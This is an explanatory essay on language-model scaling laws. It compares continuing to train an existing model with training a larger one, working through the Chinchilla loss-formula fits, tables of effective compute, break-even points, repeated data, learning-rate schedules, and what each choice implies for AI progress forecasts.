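# Training the same model longer or training a larger one, and what each implies for AI forecasts

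## Parameters, tokens, compute and checkpoints

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a huge set of numbers that a developer adjusts until the program predicts text well. This adjusting, called training, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and developers have improved their models in large part by doing more of it. *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says that more computing power, electricity and data have "consistently led to better performance". According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and Anthropic's spending on computing is growing by a factor of about four a year.

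A developer that gets more computing power can keep training its current model, enlarge that model and train it further, or train a larger one from scratch. Anyone who forecasts AI progress from computing budgets has to assume one of these uses, and many forecasts leave the assumption unstated.

### How developers build a model

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter, and a model's size is its number of parameters (N). GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

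A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, treats a scientific paper of 8.4 pages at 500 words a page as about 5,600 tokens, or roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Training tokens (D) are all the tokens a model processes in training, and a passage processed twice counts twice.

At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in ten gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over all the text, and training makes small changes to the parameters to reduce it. The loss never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language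 Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, describes the loss as a fixed floor plus two parts, one that shrinks as the model gets larger and one that shrinks as it processes more tokens. Those two parts together are the excess loss, the only loss that a bigger computing budget can remove. In this description, extra tokens do not reduce the part that depends on size.

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large and varied body of text to become a base model. Post-training then refines the base model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

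*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and intermediate results. The larger model has 32 billion parameters. Its pre-training ran through about 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by two short stages of about 100 billion tokens each, one weighted towards mathematics and code and one made up of long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine more. The team trained this base once and produced two models from it, one that reasons at length before it answers and one that answers directly.

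The ratio of 47 to nine comes from one laboratory working at modest scale, and it may be very different at the largest companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad scientific review by international experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, and less from size alone.

### Counting the compute

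Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For pre-training there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. Hoffmann and colleagues took the formula from earlier work at OpenAI, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Olmo model, still uses it to compare models by training compute.

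Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the same formula gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though its makers did not publish this figure. Olmo 3 is less than half the size of Chinchilla but took nearly twice the compute, because it was trained on almost four times as many tokens. A model's size alone is therefore a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

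Models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ in quality. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an older DeepMind model that had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The split between parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal, and Gopher's was far from it.

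In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process each token, so N in the formula should count only those. The formula also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model has to generate its own attempts before they can be rewarded.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, taken during training or at the end. Developers save many of them. *OLMo* (2024), the first report in the Olmo series, describes a release with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 training steps. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of Chinchilla's size would take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Remaking it would take another 6 × 10²³ operations, so it is tempting to reuse it.

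Continuing a finished run is slightly harder than loading the checkpoint. Hoffmann and colleagues cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, by a factor of ten over a run, and got the lowest final loss when they matched that decline to the planned number of tokens. A finished model's learning rate has already reached the end of its decline, so a developer who wants to continue training has to choose a new schedule.

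### What to do with more compute

| Choice | Size (N) and tokens (D) | What the developer keeps | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the existing model | N stays the same, D grows | All learned parameters, and the same cost per token in use | Any cut in the part of the loss that depends on size; freedom to change the design |
| Enlarge it, then train further | Both grow | The learned parameters, as the core of a larger network | Low cost in use, and the assurance of a standard method |
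| Start a larger model from scratch | The developer chooses both afresh | Data, code and experience | All the compute that went into the old parameters |

A developer can continue training a model in two ways. The first is to add post-training, which builds on all the earlier training. Companies do this routinely, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, continual fine-tuning keeps large models up to date without repeating pre-training. The second is to give the base model more pre-training, usually called continued pre-training. This improves the base model, but the developer will probably have to redo much of the post-training, because it was fitted to the old base.

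Model growth means adding parameters to a trained model so that the larger network starts out about as good as the smaller one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) documents an early case, OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained over ten months to play the video game Dota 2. During training, the team changed what information the network received and sometimes its architecture, so the old parameters no longer fit. The report calls training from scratch "the safe and common response" to this problem. Because the run was long and expensive, the team instead developed "surgery", a set of operations that convert the old parameters into a new set, possibly of another size, that plays equally well. Training then resumed. The team performed more than twenty surgeries and also had many failed attempts. This shows that a model can keep its skill when its size changes. It is weak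 evidence about whether growth is worthwhile for a language model, which learns mostly from a fixed body of text and at far greater scale.

Starting from scratch discards all of the old model's parameters but gives the developer the most freedom. The developer can choose the new model's size and number of training tokens together, adopt a newer architecture and use cleaner data from the first step. It also means repeating the whole of pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The old model's outputs can still be used to train the new one, a technique known as distillation.

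### From spending to expected capability

Forecasters usually start from spending rather than from N and D, because spending has a visible trend, and convert it step by step into a quantity that tracks capability. For its interactive model, Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million and that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute.

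Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, measured relative to a reference date. If a new technique reaches the same performance with half the operations, each operation counts as two. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson writes effective compute as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent on the largest training run. A forecaster can project each factor separately and add the growth rates to get the growth rate of effective compute.

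*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the software term from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. On the central estimate, a developer who spent the same $61 million on the same chips one year later would have about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. The estimate leaves out post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark scores and estimated somewhat faster progress.

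Effective compute is attractive as a measure because it puts AI progress and the requirements for future AI on one scale. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, and at that pace, crossing the gap would take four years. Davidson's own simulation, in which AI speeds up the research, has a median of three years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also multiplies software efficiency by training compute. It sets its requirement by extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate.

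*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon as a function of effective compute, using OpenAI's own spending projections, which level off towards 2030. It projects that AI systems will first complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the current trend in time horizons continues.

A single figure for compute doesn't show how it was split between model size and training tokens, which may have affected the results of Whitfill and colleagues. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute but flattened at the top. One possible cause was that the Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same body of text, so the number of tokens per parameter fell as the models grew. The researchers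 replaced each model's actual compute with the compute that a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss. The share of variation explained by a single slope then rose from 0.906 to 0.949. This change is in the expected direction, but with two families and 30 data points they do not call it decisive.

The software term has a similar problem, because part of what forecasters count as better software is a better choice of how large a model to train. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that measured gains depend on the scale of the run and come in jumps. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from the move to the transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from the new balance of model size and training tokens that Hoffmann's team proposed. A forecaster who projects that gain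 forward while assuming that new compute goes into a model of unchanged size is making incompatible assumptions.

### What "100 times more compute" leaves open

If physical training compute is forecast to rise to 100 times that of Chinchilla, or about 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the forecast fixes the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) but not their individual values.

If the model stays at 70 billion parameters, the compute is enough to train it on 140 trillion tokens. That is more than 15 times the nine trillion tokens of cleaned text that the Olmo 3 team had collected for pre-training, and the part of the loss that depends on model size would not change. If the developer instead trains a new model and scales parameters and tokens equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the model has 700 billion parameters and trains on 14 trillion tokens. Both runs use the same compute, but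 there is no reason to expect the same capability.

A training run may also start from an old checkpoint, which adds the checkpoint's compute to the total. If the new run uses 100 times as much compute as the old one, the total is 101 units instead of 100, which hardly matters. If it uses only twice as much, the total is three units instead of two, or 50% more. This assumes the old compute should count in full, even though it trained a smaller network with older methods.

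## What training longer buys compared with training larger

We can estimate the difference in loss between the 70-billion-parameter model and the 700-billion-parameter model after 100 times Chinchilla's compute by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. These formulas also show that the choice between training longer and training larger hardly matters when the increase in compute is small.

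### The advice of 2020 and the correction of 2022

The first widely used advice, from OpenAI, was to put most additional compute into model size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens to C^0.27, where C is training compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They recommended training very large models and "stopping significantly before convergence", while the loss is still falling.

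Developers behaved accordingly. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG all trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer two years later. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training tokens in three ways. They varied the number of tokens for models of fixed size, varied the model size at fixed compute, and fitted a formula to all the final losses at once. The exponent for model size was 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and the exponent for tokens was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Ten times the compute should then go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as many tokens.

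Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team measured short runs. Kaplan's team used one learning-rate schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and treated the loss partway through as the loss of a shorter run. A model partway through a long schedule does worse than a model whose schedule ends at that point, so training on fewer tokens looked less effective than it is. Most of Kaplan's 2020 models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters.

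The best-known evidence for the correction is that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher at equal compute. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and averaged 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), which lowered the loss in separate tests and so may explain part of its advantage. Hoffmann's team ran a better-controlled test at a much smaller scale. For 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule put the best model size at about 4.7 billion parameters and their own rule put it at about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

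Both sets of advice are about how to split a budget when training a new model. A developer that already has a model needs to know the loss for any pair of N and D, including pairs that are far from balanced. Only Hoffmann's third method, the fitted formula, provides that.

### The loss formula and its two fits

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, A/N^α is the size term, and B/D^β is the token term. The exponents α and β set how fast the two terms shrink, and A and B set how large they are to begin with. Researchers fit the five constants to measured losses.

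The constants that Hoffmann's team published turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The published constants implied that a compute-optimal model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla trained on 20, and the other two methods also pointed to about 20.

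Besiroglu's team found two causes. Hoffmann's paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also made the error ranges so narrow that, by the replicators' estimate, they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

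| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

In the new fit, α and β each have a standard error of 0.02. With the fitted values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the token term by about 22%. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974, the sum of a floor of 1.817, a size term of 0.081 and a token term of 0.075. Its excess loss, the part above the floor, is 0.157, compared with 0.182 for Gopher, whose token term is much larger. The fit also implies that a balanced run could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

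### Where the balance lies

For a fixed amount of compute, N × D is fixed too, so a developer that makes the model 1% larger has to train it on 1% fewer tokens. The larger size reduces the size term by α per cent of its value, and the lost tokens raise the token term by β per cent of its value. The exchange stops paying when the two changes are equal:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This condition defines a compute-optimal model. Combined with C = 6ND, it gives the best size and the best number of tokens for any budget:

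N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β))

On Besiroglu's fit the exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so size and tokens grow almost equally. Substituting them into the formula shows that both terms, and so the whole excess loss, fall in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

which is about C^(−0.178). If a developer always splits its compute in the best way, doubling the compute removes about 12% of the excess loss, and multiplying it by ten removes about a third.

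The same condition explains why, near the optimum, a small increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same amount whether it goes to training longer or training larger. At the optimum, the size term makes up a share β/(α+β) of the excess loss. A 1% increase in size reduces that term by α per cent, so it reduces the whole excess loss by αβ/(α+β) per cent. A 1% increase in tokens reduces the other term, which has a share α/(α+β), by β per cent, so the total reduction is the same. Using 10% more compute entirely for extra tokens lowers the loss as much as 9.9% more compute divided optimally between size and tokens.

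Training a model longer and training a larger one have different effects only because their gains accumulate differently. Each further round of training reduces the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens, which earlier rounds have already reduced, and leaves the part that depends on model size unchanged.

### The same model with many more tokens

The table below starts from a compute-optimal model and increases its training tokens while keeping its size fixed, so total compute rises by the same factor. It is a calculation from the two fits, not a published result. The last two columns convert the resulting loss into the compute a compute-optimal model would need to reach it.

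| Tokens and compute, as a multiple of the original run | Excess loss left at the same size | Excess loss left with the best split | Worth in well-split compute (Besiroglu and colleagues) | Worth in well-split compute (Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 88% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 72% | 66% | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 60% | 44% | 17 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 29% | 28 | 59 |
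| No limit | 51% | 0% | 42 | 158 |

The row for 100 can be worked out from Besiroglu's fit. The size term is 51.3% of the original excess loss and does not change. The token term is the other 48.7%, and training on 100 times the tokens shrinks it to 18.6% of its original value, or 9.0% of the original excess loss. The total is then 60.3% of the original excess loss. With the best split of compute between size and tokens, excess loss falls as C^(−0.178), so reaching 60.3% takes about 17 times the compute.

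The ceiling in the last row is (1 + α/β)^(1/α + 1/β), which depends only on the exponents because A, B and E cancel. It is sensitive to small changes in the fit. The rounded exponents that Hoffmann's team printed, 0.34 and 0.28, give a ceiling of 177, while the unrounded ones give 158. Moving Besiroglu's two exponents by one standard error each, in opposite directions, gives ceilings from about 32 to 58.

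Because of this ceiling, no amount of extra training lets a model match a compute-optimal model more than about 6.8 times its size. With ten times the tokens, it matches a compute-optimal model 2.5 times its size, and with 100 times the tokens, it matches one 4.3 times its size.

The blog Educating Silicon used the same fit to do the reverse calculation, holding the loss constant and shrinking the model. A model with half the parameters reaches the same loss with 2.5 times the tokens and 26% more compute. A model with a fifth of the parameters needs about 15 times the compute, and one with 15% of the parameters needs nearly 600,000 times. The blog then estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B, which trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, should perform like a compute-optimal model of 260 billion parameters. That estimate looks like a mistake, because the blog's table gives tokens as a multiple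 of the larger model's tokens, whereas Llama's tokens are ten times the compute-optimal number for its own size. On the fit, Llama should match a compute-optimal model of about 180 billion parameters.

For the example at the start of this section, Besiroglu's fit gives a loss of 1.913 for the 70-billion-parameter model on 140 trillion tokens and 1.886 for the 700-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion. The gap of 0.027 is small next to the totals because most of each total is a floor that more parameters or data can't reduce. Training Chinchilla for longer would remove 39% of its excess loss, the part above the floor, and training the larger model would remove 56%. A forecast that assumes the full benefit of 100 times the compute, when the developer has kept the old model size, overstates the gain in effective compute by a factor of about six.

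These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The largest of Hoffmann's fixed-compute experiments used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute is nearly 20,000 times larger. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* how uncertain such extrapolations can be. They took four published sets of training runs, including Besiroglu's reconstruction, and searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, equally good fits gave predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 on one set of runs and 146 on another. In a synthetic example, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

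Mlodozeniec and Frei kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter in these comparisons, so they measured how fast loss falls with compute rather than comparing longer training with larger models. The ceiling depends on the same exponents, though, so it must be at least somewhat uncertain too. Hoffmann's other methods offer only a limited independent check. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the method that fixes compute and varies size, which arise when the losses rise unevenly on either side of the best size or when the tested sizes are not centred on it.

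The first rows of the table are much more reliable than the last ones. The two fits agree to within a few per cent at twice the tokens, but they differ by about 15% at ten times and by half at 100 times. One argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on any fit. Educating Silicon cites work at Meta estimating that a language model can store about two bits per parameter.

### When the developer has already paid for the first run

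The table counts all compute, including that of the original run. A developer with a finished model has already used that compute, so only the new compute matters for its decision. The original compute still contributes if the developer continues training the model, but it is lost if the developer starts again.

Suppose a compute-optimal model took one unit of compute to train. The next table gives the value of each choice for several new budgets, again measured in well-split compute and using Besiroglu's fit.

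| New compute, in units of the original run | Worth if the developer continues the old model | Worth if it starts a new, compute-optimal one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 99 | 17 | 99 |

With one new unit of compute, starting again would only reproduce the existing model, while continuing to train it nearly doubles its effective compute. This advantage disappears at about 3.9 new units, when the old model has trained on about 4.9 times its original tokens. Beyond that point, a new and larger model reaches any given loss with less new compute. On Hoffmann's fit, the break-even comes a little later, at about 5.6 times the original tokens with the unrounded constants and 5.7 with the printed ones. The ceilings in the two fits differ by a factor of almost four, but the break-even points are similar because they lie close to the data.

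Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year. If the compute for a single training run grew at that pace, a developer that had trained a compute-optimal model would nearly reach the break-even point after one year.

Several assumptions favour continuing. The calculation assumes that a resumed run is as good as one planned at full length from the start, although a reused model may learn new material less readily. It also gives the new model no benefit from a year of better methods, which Ho and colleagues estimated to be worth about 2.7 times the compute. If the new model got all of that benefit and the old one got none, continuing would be cheaper only up to about 1.6 times the original tokens. Better data and a better optimiser can help an old model too, so the real break-even probably lies somewhere between 1.6 and 4.9 times. The calculation also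 leaves out the cost of serving a larger model to users, and including it would favour the old size.

How much longer a model is worth training also depends on how many tokens it has already had. An overtrained model has had far more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. If a model has had ten times its compute-optimal number, the size term makes up most of its excess loss. Training a new, larger model then becomes the less compute-intensive way to reach a lower loss before the old model's tokens have doubled again. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with about 180 tokens per parameter, is close to this point. A model like Gopher, which had too few tokens for its size, can benefit from much longer training.

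### Does the formula hold for models trained far past the optimum?

Hoffmann's team designed its experiments to find the best split, so they provide less evidence about models far from it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested such models directly in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three bodies of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. In their early tests, about 20 tokens per parameter was close to compute-optimal, so the most heavily trained models had about 32 times that ratio.

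They simplified the formula by assuming that α and β are equal. The excess loss can then be written as a function of the compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

excess loss = (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Here η is half of α, and a and b are constants. As compute grows, the excess loss should fall at the same rate for every fixed M. On a logarithmic chart, a higher M should shift the line up or down without changing its slope. The measured losses did form parallel lines.

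In a harder test, the researchers fitted the constants to five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters, and used them to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. That run took 300 times the compute of the five small runs together. The prediction missed the measured loss by 0.7%. Because most of the total loss is floor, a small percentage error in the total can be a large percentage error in the excess loss. By Besiroglu's constants, which come from different data, the error here would be about 4% of the excess loss, or roughly 20% in equivalent compute. That is still a good prediction for a model whose excess loss comes mostly from the size term, where a wrong ceiling would show up.

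The formula also predicted the same model's average error on 17 language tasks to within 3.6%, although its predictions for individual tasks were much worse. Models with 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter were roughly as efficient as those with 20, which fits the finding that doubling the tokens of a compute-optimal model barely reduces efficiency. Gadre and colleagues did not test models beyond 6.9 billion parameters, and they left open how much of the benefit of overtraining survives post-training. The second gap matters more for forecasters, since people use models after post-training.

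A popular objection denies that smaller models level off at all. The blog post *Chinchilla's Death*, written in the week that Meta released Llama 2, claims that the researchers behind the scaling laws stopped training each small model as soon as a larger one overtook it, so nobody knew how the small models would have done with more training. The post plots the losses of Meta's Llama models against the computing time each took. The smaller models learn faster at first, then slow down, and the larger ones overtake them. After that, according to the post, the smaller models improve in a nearly straight line and catch up again. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model took about 9.3 times as many processor-hours as the 7-billion-parameter one, and the post suggests that the smaller model might have reached a lower loss if Meta had spent all those hours on it.

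Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size for four planned lengths that spanned a factor of 16. They fitted the formula to the final losses, not to the points where one curve crossed another, so the claim about stopping doesn't match what they did. The objection is also wrong about the formula itself. Under the formula, a small model keeps improving for as long as it trains, even after 1,000 times the tokens. Gadre's heavily overtrained models also kept improving, at the rate the formula predicted.

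The formula and the blog post disagree about the 7-billion-parameter Llama. By Gadre's count, that model trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, or some two trillion tokens. In Besiroglu's fit, training on 9.3 times as many tokens lowers its excess loss from about 0.25 to 0.21, a 15% improvement. The 70-billion-parameter model has an excess loss of about 0.15. The smaller model's size term alone is about 0.18, so under this fit it could never match the larger model, however many tokens it trained on. These values are rough because Meta used different data, but the gap is wide.

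Some of the crossings in the Llama charts have a simpler explanation. The 34-billion-parameter model finished training after about one million processor-hours, when the 70-billion-parameter model was about 60% of the way through its run. Comparing them at that point favours the smaller model because, as Hoffmann's team had shown, loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than loss at the end of a run planned to stop there. The team had criticised the 2020 study for the same mistake. The schedule probably also causes part of the steep decline in loss near the end of a run, and if so, it is unsafe to extend that decline as a straight line.

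The objection is right that developers can train a small model far past the compute-optimal point and still get a useful return, and Meta had good reasons to do so. The fit implies that a model half as large needs only slightly more compute to reach the same loss. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that a model a tenth of the size would do better with equal compute.

### When new text runs short

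The calculations so far assume that every training token is new. In the example with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, training longer uses ten times as much text as training larger. If a developer has less text than its run needs, it has to train the model on some of that text more than once.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to measure how much worse models do when they train on repeated data instead of new data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens. Across the experiments, up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as training on new data. Further passes still helped meaningfully up to about 16, after which the benefit shrank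 very quickly.

The researchers replaced D in the loss formula with an effective number of tokens, D′. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass, then

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and is fitted at about 15. Four passes over a text are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much, and the limit for any number of passes is 16 times as much.

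If the original, compute-optimal run has already used all the available text once, combining this with the table for a fixed model size gives a much lower ceiling. On Besiroglu's constants, training on ten times the original tokens in total, which means nine repeats of the same text, would be worth about 5.3 times the original compute instead of 6.2. Unlimited training would be worth about eight times instead of 42. If the first run used only a small part of the available text, the limit hardly matters. With nine trillion tokens of text, the amount the Olmo 3 team collected, the model that trains on 140 trillion tokens would go through the text nearly 16 times. The effective number of tokens would be about 93 trillion, and the excess loss would rise only from 0.095 to 0.098, because by then most of it comes from the model's size.

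A larger model also gets less out of scarce text than the formula for plentiful text implies. Muennighoff's team therefore discounted parameters as well as repeated tokens, and found that parameters beyond the balanced number lose value faster than repeated tokens do. So a developer with more compute but no more text should increase both model size and the number of passes, with passes growing somewhat faster. In the team's test with 25 billion different tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule called for, and correspondingly more passes, reached a lower loss than the model that followed the rule.

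This shifts the balance towards longer training, but size still matters. In the most extreme experiments, with only 100 million unique tokens, the lowest loss came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 times as many passes as a balanced single-pass run. This took about 7,000 times the compute and cut the loss by more than half. Adding other kinds of text can also postpone the limit. Mixing Python code into the training text improved performance on ordinary language tasks about as much as doubling the number of tokens.

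Extra passes over the same text can make a model worse, but the formula for D′ only allows for them to become useless. In the experiments, the loss of some models, such as those that went through their text 44 times, started to rise partway through training. A developer that spent 100 times the compute on an old model and an old body of text would risk ending up with a worse model than it had at an earlier checkpoint.

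## The value of a finished larger model

For a good part of the run, a developer that trains a larger model from scratch will have a worse model than the one it already owns. The new model starts from random parameters, and each token takes more compute because the model is bigger. The loss formula gives an estimate of how long the new model will take to overtake the old one.

### When the larger model overtakes the old one

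Suppose a compute-optimal model took one unit of compute to train, and the developer now starts a model 3.3 times its size, which is roughly compute-optimal for a run of ten units. The calculation below uses the constants fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. With these constants, the size term makes up 51% of the old model's excess loss and the token term 49%.

The larger size reduces the size term from 51% of the old model's excess loss to 34%. To match the old model, the new one therefore needs its token term to fall to 66% of that loss, which takes 43% as many tokens as the old model was trained on. Each token takes 3.3 times as much compute, so the new model matches the old one after 3.3 × 0.43, or about 1.4 units.

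The developer could have spent those 1.4 units on the old model instead, and that model would have improved too. If x is the new compute, the larger model overtakes the old one only when

0.34 + 0.49 × (x/3.3)^(−0.366) = 0.51 + 0.49 × (1 + x)^(−0.366)

The solution is about 4.5 units.

| New compute, in units of the original run | Excess loss of the old model, trained further | Excess loss of a new model 3.3 times as large |
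|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 131% |
| 1 | 89% | 109% |
| 1.43 | 86% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 4.5 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 72% | 66% |

Hoffmann's unrounded constants give almost the same matching point and put the overtaking point at 5.4 units.

This is later than the break-even of 3.9 units for continuing against starting again, because that comparison gave the new model the best size for each budget. At 3.9 units the best size is only about twice the old one, and a model sized for ten units is too big to train well on four. The wait is longer for larger models. A model ten times the old size matches the finished old model after about 2.9 units, but overtakes a continued run of the old model only after about ten, roughly a ninth of the 90 or so units that suit its size.

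*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether half-trained larger models have abilities that their loss doesn't show. It compared checkpoints of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. At equal training compute, the smaller models beat the larger ones, except for the very smallest. All the OPT models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two per parameter for the largest, so its training stopped long before its size could become an advantage. The study covered only one model family and multiple-choice questions, but it found no evidence that size helps before the loss has come down.

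### Why a checkpoint from the middle of a run is worse

The figures above overstate the unfinished model's performance, because the formula predicts the loss of a run that was planned to end at a given point, and most longer runs still have a high learning rate when they pass that point.

A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly but keeps them jumping around good values, while a low one lets them settle. For years nearly all developers of language models used a cosine schedule, in which the rate climbs to its peak in a short warm-up and then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to a tenth of the peak on the last step. Halfway through, the rate is still at 55% of the peak, so the parameters have not settled.

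Hoffmann and colleagues measured the effect of stopping early by training models on cosine learning-rate schedules planned for up to five times the actual length of the run. The models were clearly worse when the planned length exceeded the actual length by more than 25%. A developer that stops such a run before about 80% of its planned length therefore gets a worse model than the same compute could have produced with a shorter schedule.

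Continuing to train a model past the planned end of its run means raising the learning rate again. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* that this makes the loss jump and that the model recovers only slowly.

They tested an alternative called warm-up, stable, decay (WSD), in which the rate warms up, stays constant for most of the run and falls to zero in a short final stage. With a model of 210 million parameters, a decay over the last 20% of the steps matched the best cosine schedule at several run lengths. In a long run of 200,000 steps, 10,000 steps of decay were almost enough to match cosine. A model with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.23 on standard benchmarks under WSD and 46.26 under cosine. The group had the budget for only a short run at eight billion parameters,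 where the two schedules again matched.

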